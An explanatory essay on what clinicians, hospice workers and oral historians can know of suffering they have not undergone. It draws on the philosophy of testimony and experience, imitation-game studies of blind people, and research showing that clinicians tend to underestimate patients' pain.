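# What clinicians, hospice workers and oral historians know of suffering they have not undergone

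## What does it mean to know suffering secondhand?

Secondhand knowledge of suffering is what someone learns about a hardship from other people's accounts, or from watching them, without undergoing it. Nearly everyone has some, but people in a few occupations acquire a great deal. Doctors and nurses hear about pain every working day, hospice workers sit with people who are about to die, and oral historians record survivors' memories of war and persecution. The public tends to credit these people with a deep understanding of what they have heard, but patients and survivors have also accused them of misjudging, disbelieving and growing numb. Philosophers have long asked how much anyone can learn about an experience from outside it. The question now has a practical side because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about suffering mostly from text.

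Theresa Brown, a nurse in Pittsburgh, worked on a hospital cancer ward and then moved to palliative care, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness rather than the disease. She visited dying patients at home. At the time of the radio interview in WYSU's *A Nurse Reflects On The Privilege Of Caring For Dying Patients* (2015), Brown and the people closest to her were healthy, and she knew serious illness only through her patients. She was later treated for breast cancer and wrote a book about it, which she discussed in The Doctor's Art's *When a Cancer Nurse Becomes a Cancer Patient*. Nurses who care for the dying can witness many deaths, and a former hospice nurse writing in Elephant Journal recalls seeing hundreds in about a year.

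### Four kinds of knowledge

Brown knew how dying usually goes. One woman she met wanted to keep feeding her dying husband, and felt that stopping would mean letting him starve. Brown explained that the body slows down near the end and no longer needs food, and that a forced meal can sit undigested in the stomach and make the person more uncomfortable. This is knowledge of *general patterns*, which covers what tends to happen in a hardship, in what order, and what makes it worse. People can learn it without dying themselves, and much of it is in textbooks.

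Knowing the *present state of one sufferer* takes something other than knowledge of general patterns. Another wife told Brown that she was not new to this and wanted a plain answer about whether her husband was dying. Brown sensed that the woman really wanted to know and that nobody else was telling her. General patterns would not have helped much here and might have misled. In Brown's experience, patients are too afraid to ask whether they are dying, so a nurse relying on that pattern might well have changed the subject.

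Knowing suffering can also mean knowing *what the hardship is like*, or how it feels to the person who has it, as distinct from facts about it. Brown in 2015 could explain why a dying man does not need his dinner, but it is much less clear whether she had any grasp of how it feels to be that man. In *Saying I Love You and Having No Regrets*, Conquer, a nurse who considered herself skilled in palliative care, describes being unprepared when her own mother was dying. The death, she wrote, gave her an inside look at the families she had been comforting. This may show that years of watching had left something out, but grief can overwhelm a person who knew perfectly well what was coming, so being unprepared does not prove that she had been ignorant. And although she now knew from the inside what it is like to lose a mother, she had still only watched other people die.

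Lastly, a nurse may know *what ought to be done*. When the wife asked her question, Brown was new to the job and too inexperienced to know that she should say yes. She told her interviewer that she would say yes now. She added that doctors can have a habit of thinking positively and not saying what happens if the treatment fails. A doctor and a nurse could agree on the prognosis and that the wife wanted the truth, and still disagree about whether to tell her, because one of them cares more about candour and the other about hope.

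The main reason to distinguish these four kinds of understanding is that different evidence would show each of them to be wrong. Records of many deaths can refute a claim about how dying usually goes. A claim about one patient's present state can be corrected by that patient, who may say "no, I'm not frightened, I'm bored". No instrument measures what a hardship is like, and the nearest thing to a test is whether people who have been through it recognise the description. Outcomes and regrets provide some evidence about what ought to be done, but people who accept all the same facts still disagree. Being right about one of the four therefore doesn't guarantee being right about the others. A nurse can correctly predict the course of a patient's bone pain and misread how he feels, or read him well and give him bad advice. Each of the following sections concerns one or more of the four.

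### How the three professions learn

Clinicians learn mostly from examination and short interviews. They see very many people, few of them for long. Unlike the other two professions, they can examine the body directly, by pressing on an abdomen or ordering a scan, and so can sometimes check a complaint against a cause. The setting also limits what they see. Brown left the hospital partly because she felt that nurses there never see people at their best. Staff wake patients at night, give them no privacy, and tell them what to eat and when. When she visited people in their homes, she mostly noticed how much more control they had. Even a brief task leaves some room for contact. On a University of Pittsburgh Humanities podcast, Brown described trying to reach down to the patient when she had come only to flush an intravenous line.

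Hospice workers learn about dying by spending time with patients. A hospice cares for people whom doctors expect to die fairly soon, and it aims to comfort them rather than cure them. Its nurses, aides and volunteers may therefore spend hours with one patient over days or weeks, often with the family in the room. The radio station KNKX profiled a hospice nurse named Butters who tries to live the last days along with her patients instead of keeping an emotional distance to spare herself grief. Spending this much time with a patient gives a worker many chances to find out whether a guess about that patient was right. But patients can describe dying only up to a certain point, so workers can't check their guesses about the rest.

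Oral historians, by contrast, usually saw none of what they study. They record people's spoken accounts of their own lives, in interviews that can run for many hours and may take place decades after the events, and they keep the recordings so that others can listen. They hear a story that the speaker has had years to arrange or avoid. Unlike a nurse on a night shift, they can ask questions and replay a passage, but they hear only from people who survived and agreed to talk.

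The categories overlap (Brown has belonged to two of them), and all three groups learn from both words and watching, though in quite different proportions. Whatever oral historians may know well, they learned chiefly from accounts, while a hospice nurse may have learned much of it by sight and touch.

### Testimony and lived experience

*Testimony* here means a person's own account of what happened to them or what they feel, offered to be believed. Philosophers use the word more widely, for anything one person learns on another's say-so. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful to human life than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers dispute when a hearer has the right to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, *reductionists* hold that a hearer needs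 positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. *Non-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it. Reductionists object that this licenses gullibility. Non-reductionists reply that the stricter rule would leave people with hardly any knowledge, since nobody can check most of what they have heard, and that it would stop small children from learning from their parents.

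The dispute affects how clinicians respond to a patient's report of pain. A clinician who follows the reductionist rule looks for grounds to believe the report, such as a fracture on the X-ray, a grimace or a record of honest reports. Some pain comes with none of these, so a clinician who applies the rule strictly cannot believe some true reports. A clinician who believes patients by default will accept those reports, along with some false ones. One argument from the same debate for believing the patient is that reliability varies with the subject. People who are unreliable about politics are usually very good at reporting which music they like. Pain looks closer to musical taste than to politics because only the speaker has direct access to it, though a speaker can also have a motive to exaggerate it or play it down.

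*Lived experience* here means having undergone the hardship in question oneself. *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, by Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the phrase as personal knowledge gained through direct involvement in events rather than through other people's representations of them. The dictionary also allows a looser, everyday sense, knowledge of people gained face to face. That sense would cause trouble here because it would give almost any nurse lived experience of dying patients, as it would Brown in 2015. In the narrower sense, she had no lived experience of cancer until she later had the disease herself.

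Some philosophers give lived experience special authority. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* presents Nancy Hartsock's standpoint epistemology as the view that socially marginalised people who engage in political activism are especially likely to gain knowledge of the conditions of their marginalisation, which makes their testimony about those conditions valuable. People often leave out the activism when they repeat this claim, but it suggests that people may need effort and reflection to learn much from what they undergo.

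It is even more doubtful that people can pass on knowledge of what ought to be done. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a friend's word is enough to learn that the taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it is enough to learn that eating the beef is wrong. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes Pessimists, who find something wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust, from Optimists, who think that if ordinary testimony is in order, moral testimony is too. A family that asks an experienced nurse "what would you do?" is assuming, like the Optimists, that moral testimony can be trusted.

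### Empathy, accuracy and the threshold for belief

The English word "empathy" began as Edward Titchener's translation of the German *Einfühlung*, a term from aesthetics that the philosopher Theodor Lipps had used to explain how people know other minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy, Lipps thought that people resonate with another person's thoughts and emotions and recreate them in themselves. Researchers now usually divide empathy into two kinds. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) defines *cognitive empathy* as understanding another person's thoughts or emotions and *affective empathy* as sharing those emotions. A nurse can work out that a patient is terrified while feeling calm, and a visitor can feel the patient's terror without being able to say what the patient is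 afraid of.

Affective empathy can lead to personal distress, which is centred on oneself, or to concern for the other person, and *The Nature of Empathy* distinguishes the two. The difference matters in a job that involves a death every week, because distress gives a person a reason to leave the room.

People can feel for someone and believe they understand her, yet still misjudge what she thinks or feels. *Empathic accuracy* is how closely a judgement of someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. In the simplest measure, a patient rates her pain at eight out of ten, a nurse guesses five, and the error is three points. Psychologists also film a conversation, ask the speaker to watch the recording and note what she was thinking at particular moments, and then test how well an observer can guess those thoughts. Both methods treat the person's own report as the correct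 answer, which is reasonable but also a limitation, because people conceal things and sometimes do not know what they feel.

When a judgement is a yes or a no, such as whether a patient is in severe pain, an average error doesn't show how often the assessor misses severe pain and how often they see it where it is absent. Suppose a trusting nurse and a sceptical nurse each assess the same 100 patients, 50 of whom are in severe pain. The trusting nurse says yes to 45 of the patients in severe pain and to 25 of the others. The sceptical nurse says yes to 25 of the patients in severe pain and to 5 of the others. Both nurses are right about 70 patients, but the trusting nurse misses 5 who are in severe pain and the sceptical nurse misses 25.

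Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates two quantities. Write *H* for the share of real cases the judge accepts and *F* for the share of false ones, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then

*sensitivity*: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*threshold*: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart, and threshold is how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes. (In medicine, "sensitivity" often means *H* alone instead.) For the trusting nurse d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and for the sceptical nurse it is 0 − (−1.28), which is also 1.28. They judge pain equally well and differ only in threshold, which is −0.64 for the trusting nurse and +0.64 for the sceptic. Because of that difference, the sceptic disbelieves 25 people in severe pain,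 while the trusting nurse disbelieves 5. If a clinician becomes more doubtful over a career, this could be a loss of discernment or a rise in threshold, and the two would need different remedies. The calculation requires knowing who really was in severe pain, and usually the only source for that is the patient, whose word is in dispute. Researchers therefore have to find or stage cases in which they know the answer independently.

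### Where language models come in

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers build one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they have it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, including books, news articles and web forum conversations. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been closer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires a model of the people in it, including what they believe and want. In *post-training*, developers adjust how the model answers by training it on selected examples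 and rewarding responses that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, responses that are correct. The resulting assistant replies to a question, whereas the pretrained model would have continued the document.

One reason people compare such systems with nurses and oral historians is the material the systems learn from. Books and forums hold a great many accounts of illness, bereavement and atrocity, so a model takes in far more testimony than any listener could, though it has undergone none of the events. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its model Claude to have, describes Claude as having come mainly from "a vast wealth of human experience" but stresses that it is not a human. A chatbot user whom Cao and colleagues interviewed similarly called AI empathy an "amalgamation of many people's different experiences", but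 meant this as a limitation.

The other reason is that the jobs have begun to overlap. Chatbots now give patients information, monitor their symptoms and offer them support. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) systematically reviews studies that compare chatbots' empathy with that of human staff. Seven years earlier, the Topol Review, which the British government commissioned to plan technology for the National Health Service, had listed empathy and compassion among the human skills that AI cannot replicate.

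Sociologists use the term *interactional expertise* for the command of a group's language and judgements that an outsider gains through long conversation with its members. This raises the question of whether a model could have something similar. The comparison with a nurse has an obvious weakness, though. Brown had not had cancer in 2015, but she had presumably been thirsty, exhausted and afraid, and could build on that when a patient described something worse. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that language models have never been thirsty, although they can learn from text how to talk about quenching a thirst.

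## Can people learn about an experience they have never had?

Many philosophers think that nobody can learn what an experience is like from other people's accounts of it. Their best-known example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In it, Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has good eyesight and knows every physical fact about colour vision, including everything that happens in a person's brain when they see red, but she has never seen anything red. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like.

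Jackson based the *knowledge argument* on this story. He argued that because Mary knew all the physical truths and still had a truth to learn, some truths are not physical. That conclusion is important in the philosophy of mind, but a nurse or an oral historian has more reason to care about the premise that all of Mary's study left her ignorant of what red looks like. The premise does not depend on her knowing everything. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, mostly prefers a version in which Mary has only an ordinary knowledge of brains and colours, and she still seems to learn something when she leaves.

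In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. He argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. This would explain why descriptions fail to teach people what an experience is like. A friend who has eaten durian can tell you truths about its taste, but they won't enable you to imagine it, much as reading a book about swimming doesn't enable you to swim. Lewis thought that magic or some future neuroscience might put a person's brain into the right state without the experience, but that otherwise someone who has never smelled a skunk does not know what the smell is like.

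### Paul on transformative experience

L. A. Paul, another American philosopher, extended the point from smells and colours to whole lives. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like before having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences and goals. Her main example of both is becoming a parent. She argues that people cannot rationally decide to have a first child by picturing what it would be like and comparing that with life without one, because they cannot put even a rough value on something they cannot picture. She applies the same reasoning to knowledge of other people. She writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country and an impoverished woman who has never left her village in Ethiopia cannot know what it is like to be each other.

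Several of the examples philosophers have added to Paul's are hardships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Chung, writing about his own approaching death, described a chasm of understanding between people who are dying and people who are not. If Paul is right, hospice workers lack the understanding that dying people have, no matter how many deaths they attend.

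Some of Paul's critics reply that people can come close to an experience before having it. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may indeed know, in which case parenthood would not transform her, because she has already been transformed. This answer preserves the definition, but it makes what someone can know about an experience she has not had depend on what else has happened to her. There is then no general rule that outsiders cannot know, and each outsider has to be considered separately.

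### Knowing in part

People behave as if other people's accounts could teach them what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war, but she has interviewed hundreds of veterans about how it felt. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, finds it hard to believe that all those interviews taught Sherman nothing about what war is like.

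His solution is to separate three grades of knowledge. All of them consist in knowing, of some way *w*, that *w* is a way it feels to go to war. They differ in where the person's idea of *w* came from:

- *Gold*: from attending to her own experiences of war.
- *Silver*: from attending to experiences of her own that are not war but resemble it in relevant respects.
- *Bronze*: from no such experience. She knows that the statement is true, but has nothing of her own to attach it to.

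Testimony alone can give bronze, and it can help with silver. In Cath's example, an ambulance officer who has never been to war has dealt with people in shock, seen terrible injuries and felt her own reactions to them. When she talks to veterans or reads their books, she learns which of these memories resemble combat, and can think that combat must feel partly like *this*. Another philosopher, Amy Kind, calls the process *imaginative scaffolding*. A person starts from an experience she has had and adds, removes and changes parts until it approximates one she has not had.

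Cath thinks that in ordinary conversation "she knows what it is like" implies the gold grade, which is why the claim sounds arrogant from an outsider. It would still be true to say that Sherman knows better than most people who have never fought. The grades also allow for differences in how much someone knows. A researcher who has studied only soldiers' guilt and shame knows less about war than one who has also studied their elation and comradeship. By that measure, an interviewer of hundreds could know more about the range of what soldiers feel than a veteran who felt only some of it, although the veteran knows the feelings he had in a way she does not.

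In his later book, Cath ties the grades less closely to whether a person has had the experience. The abilities Lewis describes come in degrees, and people who have had an experience don't all retain them equally well. Someone who cannot form mental images may be worse at imagining a room she has often stood in than a good visualiser who has only seen a photograph of it.

People probably cannot imagine every unfamiliar experience by combining ones they have had. If a sensation has no parts, as the sight of red may not, nobody can assemble it from other experiences, and someone who lacks a whole sense has very little to build with. But war, bereavement and serious illness last a long time and are made up of many feelings, such as fear, boredom, exhaustion and shame. Most adults have had most of these feelings in some form.

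A more serious worry is that an outsider may imagine a hardship wrongly and never find out. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, cites the argument that a person who hasn't had an experience cannot tell whether she is imagining it accurately, so she could get it right only by chance. Cath replies, as Randell summarises it, that memory is imperfect too, because people reconstruct their pasts and no past experience exactly matches the next one. If an imperfect model built from memory can amount to knowledge, a good one built from imagination should be able to as well. This reply shows that a model can contain errors and still count as knowledge, but it doesn't explain how an outsider would discover those errors. The obvious way is to ask. A nurse, for example, can describe what she imagines to a patient and let him correct her.

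People who think they can imagine an experience may not ask those who have had it. In 2017 an Australian charity that raises money for homeless people gave chief executives virtual-reality headsets to show them a glimpse of homelessness. Critics pointed out that the executives knew it was not real and could take the headset off. Helen Ngo, who studies the experience of racism, warns that a white person who goes through a simulation of small racist slights may conclude that they are not so bad, because he lacks the history that gives them meaning for the people who receive them. Nomy Arpaly notes that the families of depressed people sometimes disbelieve what the patient tells them because they feel sure they can already imagine it, which leaves them worse informed than if they had taken the patient's word.

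People who imagine an experience accurately may still learn something by going through it. Randell invents an emergency doctor named Andrew who constantly imagines what his patients go through and knows exactly how the department will treat them. When Andrew has an accident and becomes a patient there, nothing surprises him, but he still comes out with a deeper understanding. An invented case cannot show that this happens, and the accounts of real doctors who fell ill are better evidence.

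### Learning the language without the practice

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, asked whether an outsider can come to talk and judge as insiders do, a question that an experimenter can test. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Towards the end of that decade he noticed that he was arguing with them about technical matters much as they argued with one another, although he couldn't do their work. This ability is interactional expertise, which *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places between formal knowledge and bodily skill.

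Reading about the practice is not enough. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reproduce an argument in which the director of a large detector project told Collins that a small prototype had already cut noise to the level the big machine needed, so the only remaining step was to make it longer. They invite readers who have followed the physics to work out Collins's reply. He asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the big machine would, and whether a new configuration might bring new noise. Most readers who feel they understand the explanation could not have come up with that question. A medical student who has read widely about chronic pain may be in the same position when a patient says something the books did not cover.

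Collins's central claim is that a community's language depends on the bodies and activities of its members, but one person can learn it without having the same body or doing the same things. There would be no tennis talk, for example, if nobody played tennis. Collins imagines that a lion cub able to speak, if it grew up among humans, would learn to recognise and discuss chairs even though its legs do not bend the right way for sitting in one. His human example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, spoke fluently about a world she had taken little physical part in. Collins did not extend the argument to computers, which he thought could not be socialised.

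Collins and Robert Evans later proposed the *strong interactional hypothesis*, which holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They call it a bold conjecture and admit that it is very hard to prove or refute. Outsiders who fail a test may not have talked with practitioners enough, and those who pass may have learned from something besides conversation.

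Ribeiro and Lima attacked the idea in *The value of practice* (2016), arguing that deep understanding rests on practice and that nobody had produced an example of expertise acquired purely through talk. Collins had visited the detectors, and the translators and trainees whom Ribeiro and Lima describe found it helpful to see the work up close. Other people had fed, washed and carried Madeleine, and she had been a daughter and a friend, so she had far more bodily and social experience than Collins's use of her case suggests.

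Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept much of this description but draw the opposite conclusion. If Madeleine could discuss parts of other people's lives that her body prevented her from sharing, she must have learned about them from conversation. They say that being near the work speeds up learning but isn't necessary, and that a visitor who looks at the steel tubes of a detector learns almost nothing about gravitational waves. This is a good answer to the claim that practice is indispensable. It is a weaker answer to the request for a pure example, because everyone who learns a community's language in the ordinary way also spends time around its members, and the lack of such an example matters most for oral historians.

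### Can outsiders pass for insiders?

Collins and his colleagues test interactional expertise with the *imitation game*, a precursor of the Turing test. Usually, a judge from a particular group types questions to two hidden people, a member who answers naturally and an outsider who pretends to be a member. The judge then says which is which. If the outsiders have learned the group's language well, judges should do little better than guess.

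Collins and Evans began running such games in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, and published the results with colleagues in 2006. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, whereas people with normal colour vision seldom hear much about being colour-blind. According to Collins's summary in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. He attributed this to colour-blind people's lifelong immersion in the language.

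Ribeiro and Lima offered another explanation, that the games reveal more about the judges than about the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think the colour-blind read traffic lights by the lamp's position, so they can catch a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Judges with normal vision have no such trick. Collins and Evans agree that the judge's skill affects the result, but reply that the colour-blind judge learned of the mistake by talking to people who see colours, which is itself interactional expertise. Whatever the judge asks, a pretender still has to come up with a plausible answer.

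Games with blind people began in 2007. Collins and Evans doubted their own hypothesis and expected it to fail there, but blind players did well at passing for sighted. A judge asked one of them how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. The blind player wrote that players are usually not parallel with the line, so they are badly placed to judge, and that even a line judge probably could not detect a miss of one millimetre. The answer is impressive, but a person could work it out from geometry and from knowing by touch how small a millimetre is. The players also had at least some experience of seeing, because they had lost their sight in early childhood, though this was likely before they had come across tennis or millimetres.

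Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled version in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people who had little contact with blind people to think aloud as they imagined reaching and crossing a junction with traffic lights. Everyone did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, answering as themselves, explained how a line of traffic moving alongside protects them from cars turning left, and how to use the kerb to line up a guide dog. A sighted participant pretending to be blind talked about listening to the traffic, beeping signals and feeling the road markings with a cane.

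A new group of 221 people then judged whether each of the 32 transcripts was real or pretended. The group included 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who had taught blind people to get about safely for an average of 13 years. Arsal and colleagues report the results as d′, the measure of sensitivity explained earlier, where zero means guessing. The table also converts each score into the number of right answers out of 100 expected from a judge who doesn't favour either answer.

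| Judges | Number | Real blind people against sighted pretenders | Real sighted people against blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 46 | d′ 0.94 (68 right) | d′ 0.24 (55 right) |
| Mobility specialists | 39 | d′ 0.68 (63 right) | d′ 0.40 (58 right) |
| Other sighted people | 136 | d′ 0.44 (59 right) | d′ 0.67 (63 right) |

Blind judges were clearly better at recognising real accounts of blindness than sighted students who seldom met a blind person. The specialists, who had master's degrees in the subject and years of daily contact with blind people, scored about halfway between the two groups, but their advantage over the students was not statistically reliable (p = 0.076). With only 39 specialists, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from their careers. Arsal and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people can acquire this kind of tacit knowledge through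 immersion in a group, but the specialists' scores support that only weakly.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about the specialists. They only judged accounts, and having them pretend to be blind would have tested more directly whether they had learned the language. The real accounts by blind people were also much longer than the sighted pretenders' accounts, averaging 338 words against 184, so a judge who knew nothing about blindness could have scored above chance by picking the longer ones.

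The results also count against the earlier finding that blind people can pass as sighted. Sighted judges caught the blind pretenders more often than chance, even though they could not ask questions. Blindness from birth may explain the difference. A sighted person can shut her eyes and get some idea of crossing a road blind, but someone who has never seen has no equivalent way to learn about seeing. Cath expected this limit for missing senses, and Collins and Evans had already conceded in 2015 that their strong hypothesis needed adjusting for conditions that affect early brain development.

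Of the four kinds of knowledge, these games mostly measure knowledge of general patterns, such as what blind people attend to at a junction and in what order. They test knowledge of what an experience is like only by whether insiders recognise an outsider's description, and a bronze-grade account could satisfy those insiders. They don't test whether anyone can tell what state a particular blind person is in at the moment, or whether a specialist teaches the right things.

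Researchers have used the game less often with clinicians. In *Understanding Each Other In The Medical Encounter*, Wehrens and Walters (2017) used it with eating disorder therapists and patients to explore how well each group understood the other's experience. They recommend it mainly for exploring the themes that matter in both groups' lives, which a pass rate alone would not reveal. Used this way, the game may be more useful for training therapists than for ranking them.

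### Judging pain without ever having felt it

Because suffering, unlike street crossing, is not a skill, a closer test for these professions would ask people who have never felt pain to judge it in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer did this in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006) with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which injuries cause little or no pain from birth. These patients have heard others talk about pain all their lives, but in Cath's terms they have very little from which to build silver knowledge of it.

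The researchers gave the patients three tasks and compared them with people who feel pain normally. When the patients read descriptions of painful situations and rated how much each would hurt, their ratings did not differ from the comparison group's. They were also about as likely as that group to see pain in photographs of faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim neither showed nor voiced any pain, their ratings were lower and more variable, and the clips upset them less.

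The descriptions tested knowledge of general patterns, which the patients had evidently learned from other people. For the faces and clips, they had to judge how much pain one person was in at that moment. They did well when they had the person's expression as evidence but tended to underestimate the pain when they didn't. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher ratings of pain, but this was not true of the comparison group. People seem to use their own experience of pain to judge what a sufferer doesn't show, and those without that experience may need to be especially responsive to others to make up for it. The experiment shows that someone can answer many questions about other people's pain correctly with almost no experience of it, but it doesn't show whether the patients knew what pain is like.

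Clinicians are better placed than these patients, since nearly all clinicians have felt some pain. But the pain they see in others may be far worse than any they remember.

### A stranger's report against one's own imagination

Paul's argument about choice assumes that people who cannot imagine an experience cannot estimate how good or bad it will be for them. Cath doubts this, because partial knowledge of an experience, short of gold-grade knowledge, may be enough to estimate its value. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues have collected evidence that, at least for small matters, people can predict their feelings without relying on imagination at all.

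In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph and had to imagine the date. Others learned only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed meeting him. The predictions based on the other woman's report were more accurate. A second experiment, about reactions to an unflattering evaluation by a peer, had the same result. Yet the participants believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

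The students predicted a rating, so the experiment tested whether they knew how strongly and in which direction they would feel, not whether they knew what the feeling would be like. This is closest to knowledge of general patterns, though here the pattern came from a single previous person. Such a rating is also much of what a patient wants when he asks how bad a treatment will be. But the findings from speed dating may not apply to chemotherapy, because the students already knew what pleasure and embarrassment felt like, and the strangers whose reports they used were students much like themselves.

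A report of an experience misleads if it comes from someone too different from the listener. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who intends to decline one, or who hasn't decided, cannot assume that her own chance of finding it miraculous is one half. When a change is large and unfamiliar, she may not know which of her traits make a difference, and Moss takes this as a reason to doubt that other people's reports can tell her what to expect. A midwife who has heard hundreds of women describe their labours may know which differences mattered, whereas a friend who has given birth once can describe only her own.

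## How accurately do clinicians judge patients' pain, symptoms and wishes?

Researchers have checked clinicians' judgements of suffering far more often than oral historians', mainly because the check is easy to arrange. A patient and a clinician both rate the patient's pain at about the same time, from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable), without the clinician knowing the patient's answer. If clinicians made only random mistakes, the differences between the paired ratings would average about zero across many patients.

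In most studies, clinicians underestimate patients' pain. Seers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 80 studies, covering 20,496 patients, that compared professionals' ratings of pain with the patients' own. Professionals gave lower ratings than patients in 62 of the studies and higher ratings in only one. Weak methods don't seem to explain this, because 10 of the 11 high-quality studies with more than 200 patients found the same thing. Medical reviewers usually grade observational evidence as low quality at first, but Seers and colleagues raised the grade because the gap could be large and tended to widen as patients' pain got worse.

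Even hospice doctors, much of whose work is relieving pain, can underestimate it when it is severe. *Do Physicians Underestimate Pain in Terminal Cancer Patients?* (Golčić, Dobrila-Dintinjana and colleagues, 2018) compared physicians' ratings of dying patients' pain with the patients' own. The physicians examined the patients once a week, up to four times, and gave their ratings before the patients filled in their forms. The averages were close, at 3.47 for physicians and 3.94 for patients. But among patients who rated their pain 7 or more, the patients' average was 8.17 and the physicians' was 5.56. Doctors often count 7 and above as severe and 4 to 6 as moderate, so these physicians typically took severe pain for moderate pain. Their ratings were less accurate for women.

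Some of this widening would appear even if doctors had no particular trouble judging severe pain. Two people's ratings never match perfectly, so if a researcher picks out the patients who rated their pain highest, the doctors' ratings for them will tend to lie nearer the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, by Hsu, Cheng and colleagues, five emergency physicians in Taiwan watched videos of 279 patients talking to a triage nurse and rated the patients' pain. The averages below come from the paper's full table of scores, where the effect is easy to see.

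| Group of patients | Number | Patients' average | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient said 0 | 125 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Patient said 1 to 3 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Patient said 4 to 6 | 92 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Patient said 7 to 10 | 48 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Physician said 7 to 10 | 14 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

The physicians' ratings look far too low in cases where the patients gave the highest ratings, but too high in cases where the physicians did. Regression to the mean can produce this pattern, so the widening gap is a weaker reason to raise the grade of the evidence than it first appears. But regression to the mean doesn't explain why the physicians averaged 2.3 across all 279 patients while the patients averaged 3.0. And even when it does explain an error, a patient who reports an 8 and is treated for a 5 is still undertreated.

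Later work has not overturned the finding. In a small emergency department study from 2022, *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, physicians rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70% of 77 cases and higher in 17%. *Consistency of pediatric pain ratings between dyads* (Zhou, Albrecht and colleagues, 2022) pooled 40 studies of 4,628 children. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the children's ratings was 0.45 for health professionals and 0.55 for parents or other caregivers. These figures don't show who rated the pain lower. An older review, *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings* (Solomon, 2001), suggests that the underestimation increases with clinical experience.

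### Is the patient's number correct?

In all these comparisons, the patient's rating counts as the correct answer, but doctors don't always believe it. In interviews for *Palliative medicine physicians’ experiences using the Numeric Rating Scale for pain assessment* (2026), physicians described patients who rated their pain at 9 or 10 but did not appear to be in severe pain. Some physicians recorded the rating with a comment, and others left it out of the record. Patients can have reasons to exaggerate. Hsu and colleagues cite studies in which people with foot and ankle problems gave the surgeon a higher rating than they had given the nurse, perhaps because they hoped for quicker treatment.

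Patients also have reasons to underreport their pain. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, some people said they lowered their ratings because they thought they tolerated pain better than others, or because the pain had eased by the time they saw the doctor. One gave a low number partly for fear of not being believed, and partly because they assumed the doctor knew better whether it really hurt that much. Exaggeration could account for the gap only if it outweighed this underreporting in most of the settings researchers have studied.

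Doctors also don't seem to share a better standard of their own. Before the main Taiwanese study, the five physicians all rated the same five videos, and their agreement with one another was 0.59, compared with 0.55 between physicians and patients in the main study on the same measure. Five videos are very few, but if the physicians had all been reading the true level of pain from patients' faces and voices, they should have agreed much more closely.

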